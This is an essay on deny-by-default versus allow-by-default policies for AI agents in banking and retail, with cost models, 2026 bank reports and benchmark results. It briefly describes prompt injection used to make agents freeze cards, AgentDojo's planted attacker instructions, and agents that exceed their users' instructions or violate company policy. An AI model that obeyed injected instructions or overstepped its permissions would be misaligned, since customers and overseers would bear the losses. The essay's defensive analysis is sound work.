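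A bank can keep deny-by-default and still let its agent freeze stolen cards if it writes a rule permitting this beforehand. Freezing a card, holding a suspicious payment and cancelling a leaked key are protective actions, meaning they stop or limit harm without paying anyone or revealing data. American Banker reports that Robinhood, a brokerage, already provides a kill switch, separate funds and limits with its accounts for AI agents.

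The permit rule should let the agent freeze a card but not reactivate it. A bank might have a single tool that sets a card's status to "frozen" or "active". If the rule permits every use of this tool, a thief with a customer's password can ask the agent to reactivate a card the customer has frozen. The rule should therefore match only when the new status is "frozen" and the card belongs to the logged-in customer. Similarly, permission to hold a payment shouldn't include permission to change its recipient.

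In Cedar, an existing forbid rule can override the new permit rule. If a bank forbade all changes to accounts under investigation for fraud, the agent would be unable to freeze the card when a freeze is most urgent. The bank would have to write an exception into the forbid rule.

Protective actions can do harm too. A freeze could leave an honest customer unable to pay for a hotel room, and an attacker could use prompt injection to make an agent freeze thousands of cards. The bank can reduce these risks by capping the number of freezes per hour and having staff review them soon afterwards. It can also undo a mistaken freeze, but it may never recover a payment to a thief.

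A refund with a legal deadline needs different treatment because it pays money out. The retailer can permit refunds that meet its usual conditions and pass the others to staff early enough to meet the deadline.

The list of protective actions will have gaps. One way to find them is to check, for each of the agent's existing tools that starts an action, how to stop that action and whether the agent may do so. For example, an agent that can schedule a payment may also need permission to cancel one before the money leaves. Some emergencies will still fall outside the list, so someone needs the authority to override the policy.

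### What remains of the argument

The argument for deny-by-default is strongest for actions that pay out money, grant access or copy data. People who write rules for agents will miss some of these actions, and a refusal usually leaves the money and data where they were. A company can also find wrongful refusals more easily than wrongful permissions if someone reads its logs. These are good reasons to block a new gift-card tool or an export of customer records until someone has written a rule for it, although the argument doesn't account for how often harmless requests fail and how much harm that does.

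The argument for refusing what no rule permits is a poor one when the action is freezing a stolen card. But a policy engine can't identify an action as protective unless someone has written a rule that classifies it that way.

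## The argument for permitting what no rule forbids, and how the costs compare

Refusals cost money on ordinary days as well as in emergencies such as a stolen card. A customer who can't change her payout account through the retailer's agent has to phone instead, and some customers will give up and shop elsewhere. Suppose the average wrongful refusal costs the retailer $12 in staff time and lost goodwill. The case for allow-by-default is that these costs add up to more than the harm refusals prevent.

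Most unlisted requests probably come from customers with ordinary reasons, such as a new bank account, a misspelled name or a gift going to a different address. If 999 out of 1,000 are honest, a deny-by-default policy turns away 999 honest customers for each thief it stops.

The retailer could write a permit rule for each of these requests, but rules take time. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, found that administrators often had to trace everything a program did before they knew which privileges it needed. If a rule costs $800 to write and test and saves $12 per request, it pays for itself in about five months when three customers make the request each week, but in 67 years when one customer makes it each year. A retailer with a thousand such rare requests would have to spend $800,000 to save $12,000 a year, so it will never write rules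 for them all.

Frequent refusals also push staff to grant broad permissions. Povey's own software had a shortcut that authorised every action of a given command, and he warns that this causes problems if the command isn't fully trustworthy. After a month of complaints, a retailer's staff might similarly permit the agent to use every account tool. That could allow more harm than an allow-by-default policy with a carefully written denylist. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) describes the dilemma that too much access invites breaches, while too little amounts to a denial of service for people trying to do their jobs.

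### Permitting first and reversing later

Dean Povey, a computer scientist, presented an alternative he called optimistic access control at a workshop in 1999. He illustrated it with a story about a hospital, which Zurko retells in *New Security Paradigms Workshop (NSPW '99)*. On a stormy night, the only bridge to the hospital is down, and the night staff need information that they can't normally open. An ordinary access system has no rule for this emergency, so it denies them access and the patient dies.

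Povey calls an action legitimate if the rules allow it and dangerous if they forbid it. Questionable actions fall between the two. They may be reasonable but need privileges that the user doesn't normally have. An optimistic system runs questionable actions and logs them. An administrator reads the log later, reverses anything unreasonable, and can discipline the user.

This is stricter than plain allow-by-default, because the system may run a questionable action only if it has a compensating transaction, meaning a further action that returns the data to a valid state. The retailer could permit changes to a delivery address, since staff can restore the old address until the parcel leaves, but it couldn't permit exports of customer records, because it has no way to retrieve the copies.

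Povey built a prototype called tudo for Unix. Before a program changed a file, tudo saved a copy in protected storage, and afterwards it recorded the difference so that an administrator could undo the whole session. Tudo was deny-by-default, since it ran only what its policy file authorised, but an administrator could make it optimistic with one very broad permit rule. Under that rule, tudo allowed any action it could reverse and made the others fail. A company could likewise keep "deny" as an agent's default and permit a broad class of reversible actions.

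Reversing an action doesn't always undo the damage. In one of Povey's examples, a user loosens the permissions on an important system file. An administrator can restore the permissions, but can't be sure what the user did while they were loose. Similarly, restoring the old account number for payouts doesn't recover a payment already sent to a thief.

Povey thought his method suited collaborative, urgent work such as health care, but not accounting and financial systems, where in his view the risk of fraud outweighed the benefits. He also left unresolved how to reverse messages sent to other computers. Many of an agent's tool calls are such messages, including payments and emails.

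Zurko reports another objection from the workshop, that the method assumes a large population of benign, cooperating users. Employees have a reason not to abuse their access because they may lose their jobs, but that threat doesn't deter an outside thief who plants instructions in an order note. Disciplining the agent that follows those instructions would achieve nothing.

### The attack on "default permit"

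*The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (Ranum, 2005) lists "default permit" first. Ranum recalls that early network managers blocked a few services they knew to be risky and let all other traffic in. He describes an endless arms race in which, each time someone found a weakness in another service, the managers had to decide whether to block it, preferably before an attacker used it.

Ranum also compares the length of a list of viruses with that of a list of legitimate programs. A typical antivirus program knew of more than 75,000 viruses, and some analysts estimated that 200 to 700 new threats appeared each month. Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his own computer, so listing those was far easier. When executives told him that their networks were too complicated for such a list, he asked how they could call themselves chief technology officers if they had no idea what their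 technology was doing.

This is a good answer to the complaint that permit lists are too burdensome, at least for programs. It doesn't answer the point about honest customers, because the number of known viruses doesn't show what share of requests are harmful. A person can open the same 30 programs all day while 75,000 viruses circulate elsewhere. The comparison also only partly applies to agents. The retailer can list its agent's five tools in a minute, but a list of acceptable refunds or address changes has to cover amounts, dates and reasons.

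Ranum's experience with an online banking site is closer to the retailer's problem. His client wanted to divert known attacks, but he persuaded the client to divert every request that did not match a complete list of correctly formed web addresses. He reports that the site has held up well, but this is only one site, and he gives no comparison with a similar site that used a denylist. The bank also had an advantage over the retailer, because a site has a fixed set of valid addresses, while customers keep thinking of new things to ask for.

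In 1994 Ranum wrote software that filtered a firewall's logs by discarding the entries he knew to be uninteresting and reporting the rest. A retailer that permits actions first and audits them afterwards, as with Povey's audits, would need a similar filter because nobody can read every entry. To build that filter, it would have to describe what ordinary actions look like, so much of the work that allow-by-default saves on permit rules would move to the audit.

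### Both defaults in a US government catalogue

NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, describes both defaults as ways to decide which programs may run on a computer, but its names for them are confusing. CM-7(4), "deny-by-exception", is allow-by-default, because a program runs unless it is on a list of unauthorised programs. CM-7(5), "allow-by-exception", is deny-by-default. STIGViewer's copy of the catalogue, *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, describes CM-7(5) as a "deny-all, permit-by-exception policy" and adds that the idea may also apply to user actions.

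NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* lists the controls that US federal systems should start with, depending on how much damage a failure could do.

| Control | Default | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-7(4), deny-by-exception | Allow | Not in baseline | Not in baseline | Not in baseline |
| CM-7(5), allow-by-exception | Deny | Not in baseline | In baseline | In baseline |

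NIST (2025) updated the catalogue in August 2025 but left these baselines unchanged. Agencies can still adjust them, for example if a control would interfere with their mission or endanger people, but they must consider legal requirements.

The baseline thus calls for deny-by-default where a failure would do at least moderate damage, and for neither an allowlist nor a denylist where it would do little. STIGViewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*, which reproduces a related NIST standard, describes the allowlist as the stronger policy. An allowlist also takes more upkeep. Under FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, providers must review the list at least every quarter or when something changes, according to Cloudaware's *CM-7(5) Authorized Software*.

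These controls cover programs, but a permitted program can still make a harmful payment. NIST also plans a volume of guidance on single agents and groups of agents, in a series due to be complete in 2027 (*Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, 2026).

### The break-even probability

Neither side's argument settles what to do with a particular request. One counts honest customers and the other counts possible attacks, but the better choice also depends on what each mistake costs. For a request that no rule covers, let

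- q be the chance that the request is harmful,
- L be the loss if a harmful request runs, and
- V be the value lost if the policy refuses a legitimate request.

Permitting the request costs qL on average, because the loss occurs only if the request is harmful. Refusing it costs (1 − q)V on average, because the refusal is a mistake only if the request is legitimate. Refusing is cheaper when

qL > (1 − q)V.

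Moving the terms with q to one side gives q(V + L) > V, so the policy should refuse when

q > V / (V + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, which depends only on the ratio of the loss L to the value V. If L equals V, the policy should refuse a request that is more likely than not to be harmful. If L is 99 times V, it should refuse when q, the probability of harm, is above 1%.

Suppose a customer asks to change her payout account. A wrongful refusal costs the retailer $12, and a wrongful permission costs $5,000 in stolen payouts and the work of dealing with them. The break-even fraud rate is 12 / 5,012, or 0.24%, about one request in 420. Suppose instead that she asks to change the delivery address on an order that leaves in three days. If staff catch a fraudulent change before then, correcting it costs $40, and the break-even rate rises to 12 / 52, or 23%.

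The honesty of most customers isn't enough to justify permitting their requests, as an example with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose 99 of 100 requests are honest and refusing an honest one costs $12, so that refusing all 100 costs $1,188. Permitting them all costs $5,000 if they concern payout accounts, which makes refusing cheaper, but $40 if they concern delivery addresses, which makes permitting cheaper.

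One default for all unlisted requests can therefore be expensive. If the retailer receives equal numbers of address-change and payout-change requests, refusing them all costs $11.88 per request and permitting them all costs $25.20. Refusing payout changes while permitting address changes costs $6.14. The retailer can do this under deny-by-default by adding a permit rule for address changes.

The $40 figure assumes that staff catch every fraudulent change in time. If they miss one in ten, and each one they miss costs $5,000, the average loss is $536 and the break-even falls from 23% to 2.2%. The formula also leaves out the cost of checking. The effectiveness of optimistic access control therefore depends on the quality of its audits, even for actions that are easy to reverse.

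### Adding a human reviewer

A company can also hold a request and ask a person, instead of permitting or refusing it outright. Cruz (2005), in *Re*, a mailing-list reply to Ranum's essay, agreed with him about default permit but complained that most security decisions were still binary.

Suppose a review costs $4, and the reviewer approves every legitimate request but misses one harmful request in ten. The average cost per reviewed request is then $4 + 0.1qL, or $4 + $500q when L = $5,000.

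Review is cheaper than permitting when 4 + 500q < 5,000q, which means q is above 4 / 4,500, or about 0.09%. It is cheaper than refusing when 4 + 500q < 12(1 − q), which means q is below 8 / 512, or about 1.6%. The retailer should therefore permit payout changes if q is below 0.09%, review them if it is between 0.09% and 1.6%, and refuse them if it is higher. The table gives the average cost of each decision at three values of q.

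| Chance that the request is harmful | Permit | Review | Refuse | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $2.50 | $4.25 | $11.99 | Permit |
| 0.5% | $25.00 | $6.50 | $11.94 | Review |
| 5% | $250.00 | $29.00 | $11.40 | Refuse |

When a request has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, a retailer without a reviewer would refuse it, but adding a reviewer lets the retailer grant most such requests at about half the cost. If a harmful request costs only $40, the retailer should permit requests when the chance of harm is below about 11%, review them when it is between 11% and 50%, and refuse them when it is higher.

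The result depends heavily on how many harmful payout changes the reviewer misses. If she misses half, review is the cheapest decision only when q is between 0.16% and 0.32%. If she misses more than about two thirds, perhaps because she approves requests without reading them, review is never the cheapest. Even if she misses only one in ten, review is never the cheapest when it costs more than about $10.77.

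### Estimating the chance of harm

The retailer can estimate V from its staff costs and L from past losses. q is much harder to estimate, because the default applies to requests nobody anticipated, for which the retailer may have no records. In simulations, researchers have measured how often particular policies block legitimate actions, but a retailer's customers and thieves may behave differently.

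A few harmless cases are weak evidence when L is large. To be 95% confident that q is below 0.24%, the retailer would need to check about 1,250 unlisted requests in a row and find none harmful, assuming that the requests are independent and typical of later ones. To be equally confident that q is below 23%, it would need only 12. Companies can therefore learn quickly whether to permit reversible actions that could cause only a small loss, but may wait years for enough evidence about a rare action that could cause a large one.

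Deny-by-default makes this evidence safer to collect, because staff can call a sample of the customers whose requests the engine refused and check how many of those requests were genuine before any money is sent.

### Attackers who respond to the policy

Thieves will ask more often for whatever works, so q can change, even though it is fixed in the formula.

Suppose the retailer receives 10,000 requests a month to change payout accounts and 10 of them are harmful. Then q is 0.1%, below the break-even of 0.24%, and permitting looks cheaper, at $50,000 a month compared with about $120,000 for refusing. A thief then discovers that the agent grants these requests and writes a program that sends 100 more. Now q is about 1.1%, and permitting costs $550,000. Refusing still costs about $120,000, because the number of honest customers hasn't changed.

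The number of honest requests limits the cost of refusing, but an attacker can keep raising the cost of permitting until the money runs out or someone changes the policy. An estimate of q may also be too low if it comes from a period when the agent refused such requests, since thieves had little reason to send them. This is the part of Ranum's argument about an arms race that still holds after comparing the costs.

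A company can limit the damage by capping the number of unlisted actions that run each day, so thieves can't repeat a successful request indefinitely. It can also allow an action for a trial period and stop if losses rise, but this works only if the company discovers the losses within days, and a customer may not notice for weeks that her payouts have gone elsewhere.

### Rare losses

L is an average, and a few large losses can dominate it. Suppose 99 out of 100 harmful requests cost the retailer $40 and the other one costs $500,000 because it copies the customer database. The average is about $5,040, so the break-even is again 0.24%. But a manager who looks at the last 20 incidents has about a four in five chance of seeing only $40 losses. If she does, she would calculate a break-even of 23% and permit requests with nearly a hundred times the risk that the true break-even allows.

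A small company can go wrong by relying on the average, even when the average is correct. A loss of $500,000 might bankrupt it, and it then couldn't earn the money back from later successful requests. It therefore has reason to refuse requests even when q is below the break-even value, just as a householder buys fire insurance although the premiums exceed the average payout.

A rule that forbids exports removes the largest known loss from the average, which makes it more reasonable to permit other requests. The rule doesn't prevent large losses that the people who wrote it didn't foresee.

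### Costs that fall on customers

The break-even also depends on whose losses the retailer counts. Suppose a stolen payout account costs $5,000, of which the retailer pays $1,000 and the customer bears the rest. If the retailer counts only its own losses, the break-even is 12 / 1,012, or 1.2%. When q is between 0.24% and 1.2%, permitting saves the retailer money but raises the combined cost to the retailer and its customers.

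The harm from a leaked customer record can be even easier for a company to underestimate. The person whose address or medical purchases become public may never find out which company was responsible, and so never claim compensation. If the company estimated L from past compensation payments, L would be close to zero for such a leak, and a company using the formula would permit almost any request for data.

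Refusals also cost customers money. Someone who needs her $80 for rent may lose more than the retailer does if she has to wait. If a wrongful refusal costs her $60 and the retailer $12, V is $72 and the break-even for a $5,000 loss rises to 1.4%. Easier changes mostly benefit customers other than those whose payouts thieves steal, so a policy with a lower total cost can still leave a few people with losses they never agreed to risk.

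## How each default treats cases nobody foresaw

The break-even calculation applies to requests that no rule covers. But many requests that nobody foresaw still match a rule, and the default has no effect on those.

Suppose the retailer has a deny-by-default policy and an allow-by-default policy that give the same decision in every case its staff considered. The table shows how each policy treats six kinds of case the staff did not consider.

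| Kind of case | Example | Deny-by-default | Allow-by-default |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | The retailer adds store credit | Refuses | Permits |
| Unforeseen argument | A refund of 450 Kuwaiti dinars under a cap of 500 | Permits | Permits |
| Harmful sequence | A new delivery address, then a replacement for a "lost" parcel | Permits | Permits |
| Changed circumstances | A new courier marks returns as received too early | Permits | Permits |
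| Contradictory data | Two databases disagree about a delivery | Depends on which database the rule uses | Depends on which database the rule uses |
| Unforeseen actor | Outside software logs in with a customer's password | Permits | Permits |

In these examples, the default matters only for the new tool.

### Store credit and Kuwaiti dinars

The retailer connects a tool that issues store credit and writes no rule for it. A customer requests a $620 refund for a broken television, and both policies block it because it exceeds the $500 cap. The agent then proposes $620 in store credit. Deny-by-default also blocks the credit, which is a wrongful refusal if the retailer would have been happy to give it. Allow-by-default issues the credit, so anyone who can persuade the agent to offer credit can get around the cap.

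Under the deny-by-default policy, the refund tool's permit rule covers refunds below 500 but names no currency, because every customer paid in dollars when staff wrote it. After the retailer opens a shop in Kuwait, a refund of 450 dinars meets the condition, and the agent pays out roughly $1,460 at about $3.25 to the dinar. The allow-by-default policy forbids refunds of 500 or more, so it allows the same refund. Both policies block a Japanese customer's refund of 9,000 yen, which is worth about $60.

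Fixing the rule by naming the currency makes deny-by-default stricter and allow-by-default looser, because a rule with an added condition covers fewer cases. If the permit rule covers only refunds below 500 dollars, the dinar refund matches nothing and deny-by-default refuses it. If the forbid rule covers only refunds of 500 dollars or more, allow-by-default will pay out 50,000 dinars, which the original rule would have stopped.

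An allow-by-default policy can still handle currencies safely by forbidding every refund except dollar refunds below $500, which amounts to deny-by-default for the refund tool. If the tool call contains only a number and the payment system takes the currency from the order, neither default works unless the policy engine looks up the order.

### Harmful sequences of permitted steps

Suppose the retailer permits its agent to change delivery addresses and replace lost parcels. A thief with a customer's password changes the customer's address, reports that her headphones never arrived, and receives a new pair. Each call matches a permit rule, so an engine that checks one call at a time allows both. The same weakness lets someone split a large payment to stay under a cap, or combine pieces of data that are harmless separately.

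An agent can take a harmful sequence of actions even when no thief is involved. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy something with a credit card that has no credit left. The agent moves money from one of the user's bank accounts to pay for it, although the user never mentioned that account. The bank permits both the transfer and the purchase, but the user wanted only the purchase.

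A rule about earlier actions could forbid replacements within a week of an address change, but someone has to think of that combination first. The retailer could instead apply deny-by-default to whole sequences of calls and permit only those on a list. With five tools, there are 625 possible sequences of four calls, before counting different amounts and customers. An agent that could follow only a few of them would work much like the conventional program it replaced.

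### Outdated rules and conflicting records

A rule that was right when someone wrote it can become wrong later. Suppose the retailer permits a refund once its records show that the returned item has arrived. It then hires a courier that marks parcels as received on collection, before anyone has opened them. The permit rule still matches, so under either default the agent starts refunding customers who send back empty boxes.

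Rules that block actions go out of date too. The law firm Freshfields (2026) points out that many fraud systems raise an alert when payment requests arrive in quick succession, because this used to suggest that a thief had taken over the account. An AI agent can legitimately make several requests in seconds. A forbid rule based on the old pattern would refuse them under either default.

An expiry date on each rule helps only under deny-by-default. When a permit rule expires, the engine blocks the action, and someone has to decide whether to renew the rule. Under allow-by-default, the engine starts allowing an action once the rule forbidding it expires, and perhaps nobody notices.

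Contradictory data is harder to detect than a missing order date. One database may show that a parcel arrived, while the courier's shows that it is still in transit. The engine detects the contradiction only if a rule compares the two. If the rule that permits refunds requires both records to agree, a refund with conflicting records matches no rule, and deny-by-default refuses it. Similarly, Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) lets the bank end a person's access to an account they manage for someone else if it receives conflicting instructions.

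### How broad permits weaken deny-by-default

Deny-by-default reliably stops an unforeseen action only if no permit rule covers it. The dinar refund, the replacement parcel and the empty box all fall under a permit rule. A forbid rule could still stop them, but staff would have to anticipate the problem to write one, as they must under allow-by-default.

Deny-by-default blocks a new tool, such as one that issues store credit, only if the agent's existing permissions are narrow. A wildcard permission such as "all customer-service tools" would let the agent issue store credit the day the tool is added.

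Each condition in a permit rule records an assumption, such as that customers pay in dollars. If the assumption fails, the rule doesn't match and the system refuses the request by default. But limiting the rule to dollars also blocks a Kuwaiti customer's legitimate refund of 20 dinars, so every added condition can cause wrongful refusals. The retailer has most reason to add conditions where an error could be expensive. It can't add conditions for assumptions its staff don't realise they are making.

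### Outside agents with customers' bank passwords

In October 2026, US banks faced such a case. Some customers had given their usernames and passwords to other companies' AI agents, such as Muse, a personal assistant that Meta had launched in September. The banks didn't run these agents and couldn't set their policies.

A bank's website already denies by default, since a visitor without valid credentials can't see a balance or move money. The weakness was in the rule for granting access, which relied on the assumption that whoever logged in with a customer's password was the customer. American Banker reports that when an agent uses a customer's phone, internet address and login, the bank can't tell it apart from her. National Law Review (2026) adds that such an agent has all her permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of its actions.

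There was little evidence of harm. The news site Axios reported that some agents had attempted actions their users apparently hadn't requested, according to Nair, Basil and colleagues in *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*. Axios also reported that agents had telephoned bank call centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. These claims came from unnamed sources, and Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* notes that there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money. Schwab, a brokerage with $13.3 trillion in client assets, was blocking the major agents only ten to twenty times a week, according to Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*.

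JPMorgan Chase, Schwab and Citigroup blocked outside agents that logged in as customers. Wells Fargo instead changed its terms to let customers use such agents at their own risk.

| Institution | Agent logs in with a customer's password | Read-only access to data |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks it | Through open banking providers such as Plaid |
| Schwab | Blocks it | Developing its own controlled connections |
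| Citigroup | Blocks it | Through certain open banking providers |
| Wells Fargo | Allows it at the customer's risk | Through open banking connections |

Open banking providers are companies that pass a customer's account data to other apps with her consent. This lets her use an app to track her spending without letting it make payments.

Published reports disagree on how many institutions block AI agents. National Law Review's text counts four that chose a hard block and says Wells Fargo took a different course, but its table lists only three blocks plus Wells Fargo. The fourth may be Bank of America, which PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* names alongside the other three as refusing to let outside agents move customers' money. Tom's Hardware counts Wells Fargo among the banks blocking agents, while National Law Review's table lists it as permitting them outright.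 These descriptions may conflict less than they appear to, because Wells Fargo reserves the right to block certain AI tools in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026).

Blocking an agent is like adding a forbid rule for a newly recognised actor, so it works only if the bank can detect the agent, which may be difficult. In an earlier dispute over apps that logged in with customers' passwords, Paul Kesserwani, the founder of one such app, told Bloomberg News in *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* that companies like his could easily get around blocks. He had an interest in discouraging banks from trying, but a bank that blocks agents still has to decide who pays when one gets through.

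### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Chase's new Digital Services Agreement makes the customer responsible for an agent's actions. According to National Law Review, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does, and Chase will treat its instructions as her own. If she asks an agent to pay a $90 electricity bill and it pays $900, the agreement treats the $900 payment as authorised by her. National Law Review gives the effective date as January 1, 2027, but More, in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, reports that it took effect on October 27, 2026.

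Citi adopted similar terms in November. More reports that the terms cover an agent that misunderstands its instructions or exceeds its authority, and anyone who obtains the customer's login through a leak by the agent's provider. Citi says that, subject to applicable law, it need not investigate whether an action went against the customer's instructions. Chase and Citi therefore combine a block with liability terms much like Wells Fargo's. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that PNC and Citizens followed, and that customers face no extra liability when they use Citi's own AI tools.

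These terms may not settle who pays. Regulation E, a US federal rule, protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that if a consumer gives an agent her credentials to make payments, the law presumes that she authorised a transfer even when the agent went beyond what she wanted. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, says that the legal limit on consumers' losses may not apply. But Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026), from another law firm, warns that banks may have to cover agents' errors. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that a bank's warning doesn't automatically override federal protections.

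One can reasonably argue that the customer should pay, since she chose the agent and the bank can't inspect it. But a liability term only moves the loss, and a bank that pays none of it has less reason to check a suspicious transfer.

### Deposits and customer choice

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep outside agents away from customers' money. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo warned that AI assistants could automatically move customers' cash from checking accounts, which pay about 0.1% on average, to accounts paying 3.3% to 5%.

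A customer with $10,000 in checking would earn $400 a year in interest instead of $10 if an agent moved the money to an account that pays 4%. If the bank blocks the agent, she loses $390 a year and the bank keeps a low-interest deposit. If the bank counts only its own gains and losses, V in the break-even formula is negative in this case, so the bank would gain by refusing even if agents never made mistakes.

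Not every banker expects this to happen. Pan (2026), in *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*, quotes Charlie Scharf, chief executive of Wells Fargo, as calling the idea "completely overdone" because customers can already move their money online very quickly. Wells Fargo is also the only bank in the table that did not block agents outright, though one bank is weak evidence about motives. A better test will come when agents can identify themselves and accept limits, because a bank worried only about security would then have much less reason to block them, while a bank protecting its deposits would still want to keep them out.

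The case for customer choice is that the money belongs to the customer, and some useful services need more than read-only access. Kesserwani's app, Cushion, won its users almost $1 million in refunded bank fees by logging in and disputing the charges. A bank urged him to use an approved intermediary instead, which he feared would stop Cushion from disputing fees. Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026) quotes the investor David Sacks, who wants banks to support agents that customers direct. He points to American Express, whose connection to Muse lets customers grant, limit and revoke access. Sacks accepts read-only access as an interim step and urges caution about giving agents full access with a customer's password.

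Wells Fargo's agreement from May 2026, which predates its terms on AI agents, lets a customer appoint another person as a delegate, who can either only view an account or also make transactions. It treats the delegate's transactions as authorised by the customer, including those she "did not want or intend". The newer terms for AI agents are similar, but a delegate has a separate username, so the bank can limit or end the delegate's access without locking out the customer. It can't do that with an agent that uses her password.

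A bank could offer agents the same thing. National Law Review reports that Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy to tell companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. Freshfields suggests fraud checks could also use the agent's identity token, its transaction history and the user's original instruction. The bank could then write rules for agents instead of applying the customer's rules to them. US law may eventually affect this choice. A 2024 federal rule would have required banks to share data with third parties that customers authorised, but a court blocked its enforcement and the regulator is reconsidering it.

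### Responses between yes and no

A company can configure its policy engine to respond to an unforeseen action in ways other than running or refusing it. The engine can limit the agent to reading data, simulate the action, delay it or refer it to a person.

Under a **read-only fallback**, the engine permits an unlisted call if it only reads data and refuses it if it changes anything. Schwab plans something similar for outside AI models, which will be able to retrieve balances and research but not move money. IBTimes UK points out that this limit comes from the permissions Schwab sets, not from the Model Context Protocol it will use to connect the models. Chase lets customers choose which accounts an app can see and for how long. The retailer's staff would have to label each tool as reading or changing data, and the engine would have to treat unlabelled tools as changing data. This fallback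 protects money better than privacy, because exporting every customer's record counts as reading.

In a simulation, the application calculates what a call would do without making it, and the engine checks the result. Simulating a refund of 450 dinars would show about $1,460 leaving the retailer's account, which a dollar limit could catch. Simulation wouldn't expose a thief who changes a payout account, because an honest customer might want the same result. The tools must also support simulation, and none can reliably predict how a supplier will respond to an email.

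**Delayed execution** means that the application accepts a request but waits before carrying it out, so that someone can cancel it. This is most useful for irreversible actions. "There's really no undo button on a wire transfer," Danny Lohrfink of the software company Wealth.com says in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*. The retailer could wait three days before changing a payout account and notify the customer at her existing phone number, so that she could stop the change if a thief requested it. The notice must go somewhere the agent can't access, because an agent that can read her email might confirm the change itself. The application should not delay a request to freeze a stolen card.

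The engine can refer an unforeseen case to a human and hold the call until that person decides. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, according to The Paypers. American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming banks need to be ready* describes software from BioCatch, a fraud-detection company, that detects an agent in a banking session and asks the customer whether she authorised it. A yes approves the agent but not necessarily its next transfer. The right person to ask depends on what is uncertain. A customer knows whether she wanted to move $2,000, but only the retailer's staff can decide whether its $500 cap should apply to dinars.

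If the company uses these responses only as a default, they won't help with the original dinar refund, because that refund matches a permit rule and never reaches the default. The company also has to apply them to some permitted actions, for example by simulating every refund or delaying the first payment to any new account. This can catch a mistake in a permit rule that nobody has noticed, but it slows down some ordinary requests.

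## What tests on AI agents show

Researchers have tested agent policies in simulated companies and banks, where they can count mistakes without risking real money. Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. τ²-bench tests whether an agent can serve customers while following a written company policy, and AgentDojo tests whether an agent resists prompt injection.

### What the benchmarks count as success

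In τ²-bench, the agent works in customer service and a second language model plays the customer. The benchmark has 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, such as cancelling a flight or exchanging an item. After each conversation, it checks whether the company's database is in the correct state. An agent can break the policy and still pass, for example by making the right change without first asking the customer to confirm it. Yu and colleagues found policy violations in 52 of 239 successful retail runs by an agent with no outside enforcement.

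AgentDojo covers four settings: a bank account, a workplace chat service, travel booking, and an office with email, a calendar and files. Each test pairs an ordinary task with an attacker's goal and plants the attacker's instructions in something the agent will read. Attack success is the share of pairs in which the attacker achieves the goal. Task success is the share of tasks the agent completes for its user, measured both with and without an attack.

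Neither benchmark counts wrongful refusals directly. A refusal lowers the score only if it makes the agent fail its task.

### Turning a written policy into rules

NOMOS, the system that Yu and colleagues built, converts a written policy into rules for a gate outside the model. It works in four steps:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, choosing from a fixed list of conditions. It does this five times.
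3. Ordinary code checks each proposal against the list of tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects rules that could not work.
4. The rules that appear in most of the five attempts go to the gate.

The airline policy produced 79 proposals, many of them duplicates, and ended up as 10 rules. The retail policy went from 53 proposals to 5 rules. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in step 3 in a separate trial, the airline set had 14 rules, 8 of which could not work.

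Some of the rules block a call while a condition holds, such as a booking having more than five passengers. Others block a call until something has happened, such as the customer confirming a change. No rule grants permission, and the gate runs any call that no rule blocks. NOMOS is therefore allow-by-default, although Yu and colleagues don't use the term. They warn that if the compiler misses a clause, the gate silently fails to enforce it.

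### Violations of airline and retail policies

Yu and colleagues measured violations by checking the records of each conversation against a separate set of hand-written rules, which covered 16 airline clauses and 11 retail clauses. The agent ran on Gemma-4-26B, a small open model.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that changed something | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
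| Share of those calls that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The retail agent made almost as many changes with the gate as without it, so it did not improve merely by doing less. The airline agent made only a third as many changes with the gate, because the gate refused 226 attempts. The agent still completed at least as many tasks as it did without the gate, since many of the refused actions would have left the database in the wrong state.

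The differences in tasks completed could be due to chance. Repeating the airline tasks gave a clearer result, as the probability that the agent would complete a task in all three attempts rose from 23.0% to 37.0%. The retail gain in violation-free tasks shrinks from 6.8 points to 0.7 if the policy is read as letting one confirmation cover several changes.

Most of the 40 violations that got through the retail gate came from gaps in the rules. Twenty-one broke two clauses that the compiler had not turned into rules. One requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card, and the other bars customers from exchanging an item for itself. Another nine were calls to the tool that changes a customer's address. The rule requiring confirmation covered the six other tools that make changes but not this one.

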